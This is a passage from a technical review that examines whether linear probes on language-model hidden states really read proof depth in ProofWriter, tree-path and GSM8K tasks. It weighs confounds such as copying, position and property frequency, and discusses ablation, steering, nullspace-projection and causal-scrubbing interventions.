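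For such a proof, a probe that always puts the given fact first has an average rank correlation of

$$\rho_{\text{all}} = \frac{3}{7} + \frac{4}{7}\,\rho_{\text{derived}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{derived}}$ is its average correlation on the five derived statements. A probe that detects only copying would order those five at random, so $\rho_{\text{derived}}$ would be 0 on average and the total would be 0.43. If it gave all five exactly the same score, the total would be 0.65, because Spearman's correlation treats ties differently from a random order.

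Copying could therefore explain much of the published score, but probably not all of it. If the probe always puts the fact first, a total of 0.8 would require a correlation of 0.65 on the derived statements.

The direct test is to train and score the probe only on derived statements. These don't normally appear in the theory, so exact copying cannot help to order them. Training needs the same restriction as scoring because, in a six-statement proof, one of the five training pairs compares the given fact with the first conclusion, and a probe could learn to detect copying from that pair.

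Proofs that use a given fact late offer another check for copying. "Charlie is big" has a high label even though the theory states it word for word, so a probe that relies on copying should rank it too low. A low rank would not prove copying, though, since a model that represents the number of inferences behind each statement would also put it at the bottom. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by rewording the appended fact so that it no longer matches the theory's wording.

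### Cues among the derived statements

Even a good score on derived statements would leave other surface cues. The frequency of a property in the theory is one of them. These are the counts for Fiona's theory:

| Statement about Fiona | Depth | In the theory word for word | Occurrences of the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0 | yes | 5 |
| green | 1 | no | 8 |
| young | 2 | no | 3 |
| smart | 3 | no | 8 |
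| red | 4 | no | 4 |
| nice | 5 | no | 3 |

Ranking the statements from the most common property to the rarest gives a correlation of 0.47 with depth, both for all six statements and for the five derived ones. A single theory cannot show that the pattern holds in general, but if it does, the baselines would not detect it. The node-only condition leaves out the theory. Adding the theory's word counts to the bag of words would not help either, because these counts are the same for every statement of a problem and cancel when a linear probe compares two of them. Researchers could instead give the probe the number of times each statement's own property occurs and measure what the hidden states add.

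A probe could also be decoding the model's confidence instead of proof depth. If Qwen3 assigns more confidence to "Fiona is green" than to "Fiona is nice", the probe could rank the statements by that confidence. The ranking would still reflect some inference, since the model can evaluate the statements only by using the rules, but it would not mean that the hidden states encode a number of steps.

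In the first version of the paper, Zhong and colleagues also compared prediction errors by depth. Errors were lowest in earlier layers for shallow statements and in later layers for deep ones. This pattern would be expected if the model derived conclusions one after another across its layers, but a change in the overall level of the predictions could also produce it. The training objective rewards correct differences between statements and does not fix their absolute values. If all predictions were higher in later layers, errors would shrink for deep statements and grow for shallow ones, and the paper reports this trade-off. Comparing the order of neighbouring statements, such as "red" and "nice", at each layer would avoid this problem.

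### Probes on written reasoning

The later version of the study also probes the model while it writes out its reasoning. Zhong and colleagues stop the text at fixed points, up to 8,192 tokens, and probe each proof statement in two ways, by appending it to the text so far and by using the model's own most recent mention of it. They combine the predictions for depth, distance and direct connections into a proof graph and score its arrows. The reconstruction generally improves as the model writes more.

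These results are less well protected against confounds than those of the main experiment. A probe on the model's own mentions could use their position in the text, which usually rises with depth. Appending the statements puts them all at the same position, but the text before them may already contain the conclusions in order, so the model's activations could reflect how recently it wrote each one. Comparing the probe with a baseline that receives only the position of each mention would show how much position contributes.

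A similar concern applies to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zhong and colleagues used it as a further test, with GPT-5 mini turning worked solutions into graphs of statements. In one example, the statement that Ernesto is 11 years old repeats the problem's wording almost exactly, while the conclusion that Jayden is 4 does not. The probe, the node-only baseline and the bag-of-words baseline all scored higher than on ProofWriter, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to more informative surface cues.

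### Nodes on a written path

Dawes and colleagues asked models to find routes through small binary trees, in which every node except the leaves has two children. The task has no facts or rules, so depth means the number of links between a node and the root, not proof depth. The probing problem is still similar.

In one of the trees, the root is node 5 and its children are 0 and 3. Node 0 has children 6 and 2, and node 3 has children 4 and 1. To get from 6 to 1, a model should write the path 6, 0, 5, 3, 1. The depths along this path are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2.

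The data set has 1,000 problems. Half require a path between two nodes, and the other half require a path that also visits a given third node. Trees have a depth of 2 in 917 problems and a depth of 1 in the rest. The researchers assign the node numbers at random in every tree, so a probe cannot learn that, say, node 5 is usually the root.

The experiment used three models trained to reason at length before answering (the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen series) and three ordinary chat models (Qwen1.5). Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, reduced the hidden state at each node number in the final path to ten values. A ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, then predicted each node's depth from those values. It was trained on half the problems and tested on the other half.

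| Model | Correct paths | Depth correlation, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5B | 22.7% | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, 7B | 70.5% | 0.42 |
| Reasoning, 14B | 88.5% | 0.37 |
| Chat, 1.8B | 2.5% | 0.21 |
| Chat, 7B | 7.1% | 0.30 |
| Chat, 14B | 17.9% | 0.34 |

A correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in depth. The scores increase when the researchers keep more than ten components, so these figures do not capture everything a linear probe could extract. However, the researchers chose the best layer for each model without using a separate set of problems, which they acknowledge can inflate the results.

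Dawes and colleagues report that probes do better on correctly solved problems, and that larger reasoning models do better on both the task and the probe. The comparison between models uses a second probe, which predicts the distance between nodes. The depth correlations do not follow the same trend. The 14B reasoning model finds almost four times as many correct paths as the 1.5B model, but its depth correlation is slightly lower.

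### Depth from position in the path

On the path from 6 to 1, the two ends are the deepest nodes and the middle is the shallowest. Inner nodes tend to be shallower than the ends on shortest paths in a tree, because each inner node lies above at least one of the ends.

Across all possible paths between two nodes in a depth-2 tree, the end nodes have an average depth of 1.43 and the inner nodes have an average depth of 0.67. Predicting depth only from whether a node is at an end or inside the path gives a correlation of 0.50. For paths with a compulsory stop, the correlation is 0.36, because the stop can be a deep node in the middle. Pooling the two types of path in the data set's proportions gives about 0.41, almost exactly the highest correlation in the table.

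This calculation assumes that the nodes are drawn uniformly and that the model writes the correct path. It does not show that the probes use position, but position could be easy to read from the hidden states. The first node follows the word "PATH", and at the last node the model is about to end its answer. The question also names the end nodes, so the model can identify them without computing their positions in the tree.

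The control used by Dawes and colleagues does not test whether the probe reads depth or only a node's position in the path. They evaluated the same kind of probe after shuffling the tree's nodes, and it did worse than with the real labels. Shuffling removes the connection between a node's depth and its position, so a probe that uses only position would also do worse. They also trained the depth probe on five separate parts of the training data and found similar directions each time, but a direction that encodes position could be just as stable.

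A fairer comparison would hold position fixed. In the tree above, the path from 0 to 3 is 0, 5, 3, and the path from 6 to 2 is 6, 0, 2. Both contain three nodes, but the middle node of the first path (node 5) has depth 0, while that of the second (node 0) has depth 1. A probe that separates such middle nodes must use something other than their position.

Even then, the model might have copied the depth from the prompt. Every prompt contains a text drawing of the tree, in which a node's position reflects its depth, so the model could store where it saw each number without computing a path. Presenting the tree as a shuffled list of links would prevent this, since the model would have to connect the links to find a node's distance from the root.

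### Other trees, mathematics and ablations

Probes trained on the small trees transferred weakly to trees of depth 3 or 4, with a depth correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3 on correctly solved problems. The distance probe transferred better. Dawes and colleagues suggest that depth needs a stable reference to the root, while distance can rely on relations between nearby nodes. The depth result does not rule out the position cue, because in larger trees, too, the ends of a path tend to be deeper than its inner nodes.

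On GSM8K, Dawes and colleagues had a language model decide which steps of a written solution depend on which earlier ones. The best depth correlation was 0.49 for the 14B reasoning model and 0.52 for the 14B chat model. Position in the text is an obvious confound here too, because depth and step number are the same if every step uses the one before it. Dawes and colleagues attribute the chat model's slightly higher score to its shorter solutions, which have more links between neighbouring steps. This is nearly the same as claiming that position predicts depth better in the chat model's solutions.

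The highest correlation, 0.91, comes from two tasks in HiBench, a benchmark of questions about hierarchies. The 14B reasoning model answered 21 per cent of the test questions correctly. Depth can therefore be easy to decode even when the model usually answers incorrectly, perhaps because the question already describes the hierarchy.

On the tree task, Dawes and colleagues also deleted the part of the hidden state that lay along six directions their probes had found, five from the distance probe and one from the depth probe. The 14B reasoning model then lost about as much accuracy on previously correct problems as when they deleted the six main directions of variation in its written reasoning. Because they deleted all six probe directions together, the loss could come entirely from deleting the five distance directions.

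They did test depth separately on GSM8K. These are the losses on previously correct answers, in percentage points:

| Directions removed | Reasoning model, 14B | Chat model, 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Depth and distance | 4.40 | 39.02 |

In the reasoning model, which got 91 per cent of 400 answers right before any removal, removing the depth direction led to only one more wrong answer than removing random directions. The effect was much larger in the chat model, but a direction that encodes position in the solution might also be important for writing it. Dawes and colleagues caution that their design cannot rule out all confounds.

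### Confounds across the three studies

The table covers each study's main experiment: LLaMA on depth-1 ProofWriter queries, Qwen3 on appended statements, and the six models on small trees. "Excluded" means the confound cannot explain the main result, either because of the design or because a suitable baseline did much worse. Tree size is only partly excluded in the third study because Dawes and colleagues pool trees of two sizes, and only the larger trees contain nodes of depth 2.

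| Possible explanation | Hou and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | Dawes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the input, number of premises or size of the tree | Excluded | Excluded | Partly excluded |
| Position of the premise, statement or node | Untested | Excluded | Untested |
| Wording of the item alone | Untested: facts and rules appear to match the two heights | Excluded by the node-only baseline | Excluded by random node numbers |
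| Matches with the prompt | Untested: words shared with the query | Untested: given facts repeat the theory | Untested: the question names the end nodes |
| Frequency of the item's property in the theory | Untested | Untested | Does not apply |
| Depth visible in the layout of the prompt | Does not apply | Does not apply | Untested: the prompt contains a drawing of the tree |
| Correct answer to the query | Excluded | Excluded | Does not apply |

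## Whether the model uses the depth a probe reads

If a probe still predicts proof depth after a study rules out length, position, wording and every other confound, the hidden states contain information about depth. This does not show that the model worked out the depth from the premises, or that its answer depends on that information.

A probe can read proof depth even when the model doesn't use it to answer. If the program that generates the problems adds the line "Difficulty: 2" to Erin's problem, the model can copy the 2 into its last hidden state without doing any deduction. A probe can then read the 2, though the model's answer may depend only on the number of rules.

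Another model might run forward chaining, count the rounds, and answer "true" if "Erin is white" is among the statements it has derived. If no later layer reads the count, the model computes depth without using it. A model could also use a depth it never computed, by copying the printed label and answering "false" whenever the number is above 3.

### Questions that need the depth

"Erin is white" is true whether its shortest proof takes one step or three. A model needs the intermediate statements to answer the query, but not a count of them. If researchers erase the count and the answers stay the same, the model may still have reached every answer by deduction.

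A more direct test is to ask the model for the depth itself, such as the round in which forward chaining derives "Erin is rough" (1 in Theory A, 3 in Theory B). Researchers can then alter the model's hidden states and see whether its answer changes. Asking for the depth may lead the model to compute it when it otherwise wouldn't, so the result might not carry over to true-or-false queries.

### Removing, moving and swapping

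Three common interventions use the probe's direction $\hat{w}$, its weight vector scaled to length 1. The score of a hidden state $h$ is $\hat{w}^{\top}h$.

To remove the direction, researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along $\hat{w}$, and let the remaining layers continue from the result:

$$h' = h - (\hat{w}^{\top}h)\,\hat{w}$$

With $\hat{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (5, 5)$, the score is 7. The new state is $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has a score of 0. Every other problem also gets a score of 0, so the original probe can no longer distinguish between problems.

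Steering instead moves the state along the direction. Adding $\alpha\hat{w}$ raises the score by $\alpha$, which researchers can set to the average difference in score between depth-1 and depth-3 problems.

Swapping, often called activation patching, takes two problems. Researchers run the model on problem $b$ and store a hidden state, then run it on problem $a$ and insert the stored state at the same layer and token. This transfers everything in the state, and near the end of the network that may include a finished answer. A narrower version swaps only the score:

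$$h_a' = h_a + \left(\hat{w}^{\top}(h_b - h_a)\right)\hat{w}$$

The table gives the expected results when the model has to report the round in which the query first appears. The middle column is for the case where the direction encodes depth and the answer depends on it, and the last column is for the same case with length in place of depth.

| Intervention | Depth | Only length |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction, problems of equal length | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays at chance |
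| Move the state towards "deeper" | The reported round rises | The reported round rises |
| Swap scores, equal lengths, depths 1 and 3 | The reported rounds change | No change |
| Swap scores, equal depths, different lengths | No change | The reported rounds change |

Removing the direction is informative only if the problems have equal lengths. If length predicts depth in the data set, removal also lowers the accuracy of a model that relies on length. Steering cannot show whether the direction carries depth or length unless researchers also ask the model another question, such as how many premises the theory has. If the same shift raises that answer too, the direction probably carries length.

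### Copies that survive a deletion

These predictions assume that removing the direction removes the information. Jiang (2026) tested this in *Refit the Probe* by training a new probe after each deletion, and found that the new probe usually did as well as the old one.

The tasks were simpler than proofs. A model reads a sequence and gives a label at every position:

- In Parity, the label is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
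- In S3, it is the arrangement of three objects after a series of moves, with six possibilities.
- In Dyck, it is the nesting depth of a bracket string, from 0 to 10.

Nesting depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a model can find it by counting. Jiang trained four-layer transformers and four other kinds of network on these tasks. One of the others, Mamba, updates a running state instead of using attention.

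The original probes were accurate and selective. At their best layers, they reached 100 per cent on Dyck and at least 99.97 per cent on Parity, and their lowest accuracy was 93.8 per cent, for the transformer on S3. As a control, Jiang gave each sequence the labels of another sequence, which keeps the labels typical of each position. Control accuracy was about 50 per cent on Parity, 24 on Dyck and 18 on S3, no better than guessing from position. The control rules out position as the explanation for the probes' accuracy, but not bracket counts, which determine nesting depth exactly.

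After a deletion, a new probe on the transformer's first layer still read nesting depth with 100 per cent accuracy. On Parity, accuracy in Mamba's last layer went from 98.7 to 98.8 per cent. Across 15 combinations of task and network, each trained four times, 58 of the 60 results stayed within 0.02 of their starting value.

A hidden state can store the same quantity more than once. Suppose two entries both contain the proof depth, and the probe reads the first. Deleting that entry disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. If the model's later layers also read the second entry, its answers won't change, even though they depend on depth. A small loss of accuracy after the deletion is therefore not evidence that the model ignores depth.

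Jiang argues that a large loss is equally uninformative, because the information is still there. This is a valid objection to the claim that the model cannot solve the task without the information. But a model can use one copy of the information while another exists. If deleting the probe's direction ruins the answers, and deleting random directions with similar variance does not, the answers depended on something along the probe's direction, though that may not be depth.

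The same reasoning applies to the test by Dawes and colleagues on school mathematics. Removing their depth direction lowered the 14B reasoning model's accuracy hardly more than removing random directions did, but other copies of the depth information may have remained.

### Removing every direction a probe can find

Jiang's alternative is iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020. The researcher trains a linear probe, deletes its direction from the activations, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. The researcher then runs the model without the deleted directions. Deleting many directions can damage the model regardless of what they encode, so Jiang also deleted equal numbers of random directions for comparison.

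These are averages for the four-layer transformers, whose hidden states have 128 entries. Losses are percentages of the accuracy above chance.

| Task | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 96 | 66% (50%) | 95 | 0.1 |
| S3 | 96 | 19% (17%) | 97 | 4 |
| Dyck | 100 | 31% (9%) | 93 | 59 |
| Dyck | 32 | not reported | 83 | 4 |

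On Dyck, deleting 100 random directions out of 128 already does serious damage, so the comparison at 32 is the more informative one. On Parity and S3, the losses are far greater than those Jiang gives for deleting a single direction, which range from 0 to 4.9 per cent. (An appendix lists 19 and 32 per cent for two of the Parity models, which does not fit that range. The refitting results do not depend on these figures.)

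One of the Mamba models is an exception. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe could no longer read parity, but the model lost no accuracy. The model may have used a nonlinear encoding, or the information may have reached the output by another route. Before the deletions, a nonlinear probe improved on the linear one by at most 0.75 points at the main layers, but the linear probe's accuracy was already above 99 per cent, which left almost no room for improvement. That comparison is therefore weak evidence about what a nonlinear probe could find after the deletions, and Jiang leaves removing nonlinear encodings as an open problem.

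Jiang also fine-tuned small pretrained models and deleted one direction at a time in every layer. On Dyck, the probe for Pythia-160M was most accurate in the last layer, where the deletion reduced above-chance accuracy by 19 per cent. Four layers earlier, it reduced it by 30 per cent. For Mamba-130M, the reductions were 0.7 per cent in the last layer and 46 per cent four layers earlier. A depth study that intervenes only in the layer with the most accurate probe could therefore miss most of the effect.

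When the label is proof depth, full erasure may also remove information about problem length, or the information that "Erin is rough" and "Erin is white" are provable. A model that relies on knowing what is provable would then fail even if it never used a count of steps. Training the probes on problems of equal length protects against removing length information. To find out whether provability information was removed, researchers can check whether a separate probe can still detect provable statements after the erasure.

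### Steering towards the correct proof

The most direct intervention on proof structure in a pretrained language model is the steering experiment by Zhong and colleagues. They used Qwen3-4B on true-or-false queries from ProofWriter and steered it while it was writing out its reasoning:

1. The model writes 384 tokens.
2. The researchers find the latest mention of each proof statement in this text and take the hidden states at those tokens in layer 21.
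3. They measure how far the probes' predictions are from the correct proof graph, with equal weight on depth, distance and direct connections. They then shift the hidden states one small step in the direction that reduces this error, by at most a thousandth of the states' overall size.
4. They run the text through the model again with the shift in place, so that later layers and tokens can respond to it, and let the model continue.

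In two further conditions, they repeated the procedure at 1,024 tokens, or at both 1,024 and 2,048. They chose these settings on separate development problems. The test used 121 problems that the model had originally got wrong and 121 that it had got right, with three continuations for each problem:

| Interventions | Correct, originally wrong | Correct, originally right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 363 | 332 of 363 |
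| One | 63 of 363 | 331 of 363 |
| Two | 71 of 363 | 336 of 363 |
| Three | 73 of 363 | 334 of 363 |

Even without steering, some continuations of problems the model originally got wrong are correct, because the model samples new text after token 384. If all continuations were independent, the gain of 16 from one intervention would be about 1.7 standard errors, and the gain of 26 from three would be about 2.6. The improvement is therefore probably real, at least with three interventions, but its cause is less clear because the only reported comparison is with no steering.

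A random shift of the same size, at the same tokens and layer, would show whether the direction matters. Any disturbance might raise accuracy on the problems the model originally got wrong, because the unsteered model gets only 13 per cent of them right, and random answers to true-or-false queries would be right half the time.

The problems the model originally got right provide some evidence against this explanation. Replacing 12 per cent of the answers with coin flips would raise the first group from 47 to 63, but it would also lower the second from 332 to about 314, whereas Zhong and colleagues observed 331. However, a model's answers may be less stable on problems it gets wrong, so a random disturbance could change those answers while leaving the others alone.

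The researchers build the steering target from the correct proof, so the intervention gives the model information about the solution. They shift only the statements in the proof, which may mark them as relevant. They also push the final conclusion towards the greatest depth, and for a query such as "Fiona is nice", singling out that conclusion nearly reveals the answer. A shuffled proof graph, unlike a random shift, would test whether this information explains the effect of steering.

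The control would shift the same statements by the same amount, but towards a graph whose depths and connections are shuffled. If this helped just as much, the benefit would come from marking the relevant statements. If only the correct graph helped, its structure would matter, although the benefit could still come from the final conclusion alone. Shuffling everything except the final conclusion would test that.

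Even then, the result would not be specific to depth, because the researchers steered towards depth, distance and direct connections at once. Steering with the depth probe alone would be a closer test, but it would still need a control for position, because that probe reads the model's own mentions of the statements.

### Pruning attention heads in GPT-2

Hou and colleagues intervened on whole attention heads instead of directions. They used the GPT-2 models they had fine-tuned to find the $k$-th smallest of 16 numbers, and measured what each head's attention depends on.

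For every head, they averaged the attention paid to the smallest number, the second smallest and so on, and computed the entropy of this distribution. A head that always attends to the third-smallest number has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that attends equally to all 16 ranks has 4 bits. They computed a second entropy the same way for positions in the list. Then they removed heads in order of entropy, lowest first.

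Removing the 10 per cent of heads most selective for size greatly reduced accuracy. Removing the 40 per cent most selective for place had little effect, and for $k = 1$ the model remained accurate after losing 90 per cent of them. The number of heads removed cannot explain the difference, because removing the smaller group reduced accuracy more.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the causal relationship Hou and colleagues infer between their probe scores and the model's accuracy. They ranked the heads by entropy, not by their contribution to the probe. Any method of finding the $k$-th smallest number has to compare sizes, so removing the heads that do this would harm a model whether or not it followed the two steps of the proposed reasoning tree. The task also contains no rules to apply, so the result can't show that a model answering ProofWriter queries depends on the height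 of a premise.

### Checking a probe against a known algorithm

In a small enough model, researchers can work out the algorithm first and then ask what a depth probe should find. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) carries out the first step for a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer.

The model receives the links of a binary tree in shuffled order, a goal and the root, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. It gave the complete correct path for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. To choose each next node, it searches backwards from the goal. Suppose the goal is node 1, with links from 5 to 3 and from 3 to 1:

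1. The first layer stores each link's upper node at the token of its lower node, and copies the goal, 1, to the last token.
2. The second layer finds the link that ends at 1 and copies 3 to the last token.
3. The third layer finds the link that ends at 3 and copies 5.

If 5 is the root, the next node on the path is 3. The same procedure on Erin's theory would start at "white", find the rule that concludes it, and go back through "rough" to "cold".

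Probe results are consistent with this account. After the first layer, a linear probe identifies the whole link with an F1 of 1.00 from the lower node's token, but only 0.19 from the upper node's token, which comes earlier in the text.

Brinkmann and colleagues then tested the account with a kind of swap called causal scrubbing. According to their hypothesis, the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node that lies $\ell - 1$ links above the goal. They took two trees that share this node but differ elsewhere, and replaced the head's output in one with its output in the other. If the hypothesis is right, the replacement should do no harm. They measured the share of performance that survives, where $L$ is the prediction error (loss):

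$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

If the loss were 0.1 for the intact model, 3.1 for random guessing and 0.4 after the swap, the swap would preserve 0.9 of the intact model's improvement over random guessing. The measured fraction was close to 1 for paths of up to five links, the most the model can climb in five layers.

For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel, stores the resulting pieces of the path at tokens it does not otherwise need, and joins them at the last token. Replacing the states of these storage tokens after layer 4 with states from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four links and hardly any on paths of five, but a substantial effect on longer ones. If the model also builds these pieces for short paths, a probe could decode them there even though the answer does not depend on them.

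Brinkmann and colleagues' probes decode links, goals, pieces of paths and child nodes. A probe for the distance between root and goal would also be useful, because we can predict from the algorithm where it should fail. After layer 3, the model has traced two links up the tree at the last token. A probe there should distinguish a distance of one from a distance of two, but not four from five. If it did, either the probe would be using some other cue, such as the shape of the tree, or the account of the algorithm would be incomplete. Input length could not be the cue when the model chooses its first step, because every tree has 16 nodes and therefore 15 links.

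The distance would also be a by-product, because the model chooses its next step from the node just below the root on the chain it has climbed, and the described algorithm does not require it to count the links. Changing the stored nodes should therefore change the answer, but changing a count, if one exists, should have no effect.

Most of this analysis used prompts that list the links from the leaves upwards, and the model was tiny and trained on one task. The setup is good for testing probing methods, but the results are not evidence that large language models work upwards through proofs in the same way.

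### More layers for longer family chains

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* studies pretrained models of up to 14 billion parameters on a task closer to deduction. In one two-step story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model should complete "therefore Elizabeth is Michael's …" with "daughter". The stories have 2 to 10 steps, and the main analysis uses 100 test stories for each number of steps.

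The researchers first applied the model's own output weights to the last token's hidden state after each layer, a method called the logit lens. In several larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In most smaller models, it began to emerge at the same layer regardless of chain length.

The correct answer was sometimes readable at intermediate layers but did not reach the output. On 10-step stories, Phi-4-Reasoning had the correct relation as its top prediction in up to 50 per cent of cases at intermediate layers, but in only 10 per cent at the last layer, where it often predicted a blank line to fill in. The researchers suspect that the prompt format did not suit the model. A probe at the intermediate layers would have greatly overstated how often the model would answer correctly.

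They also changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and kept only stories in which this changed the model's prediction. They then ran the model on the changed story and swapped in a single hidden state from the original story. A recovery score of 1 means the swap fully restores the original prediction, and 0 means it has no effect.

A swap at the changed word works only until its information has reached later tokens, while a swap at the last token works once all the relevant information has arrived there. Comparing the two across layers shows when the information moves. With longer chains, it generally began to move in earlier layers, and the models used more layers to combine it.

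These swaps show that the prediction depends on the relation and roughly when the model uses it, but not that the model represents the number of steps, because the researchers changed a relation, not the length of the chain. The researchers also selected stories by whether the prediction changed, not whether it was correct, and used up to 30 for each combination of model and chain length.

After fine-tuning on the task, the models adapted their use of layers more to chain length. When the training preserved general language ability, they began combining information earlier for longer chains, but did not reach plausible answers earlier for shorter ones. With less constrained training, they did both and used more layers overall to combine information.

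Length is still a confound here, because the stories contain no irrelevant sentences, so each additional step makes the story longer. If padding the short stories to equal length removed the difference between short and long chains, the models would be responding to length and not to the number of relations.
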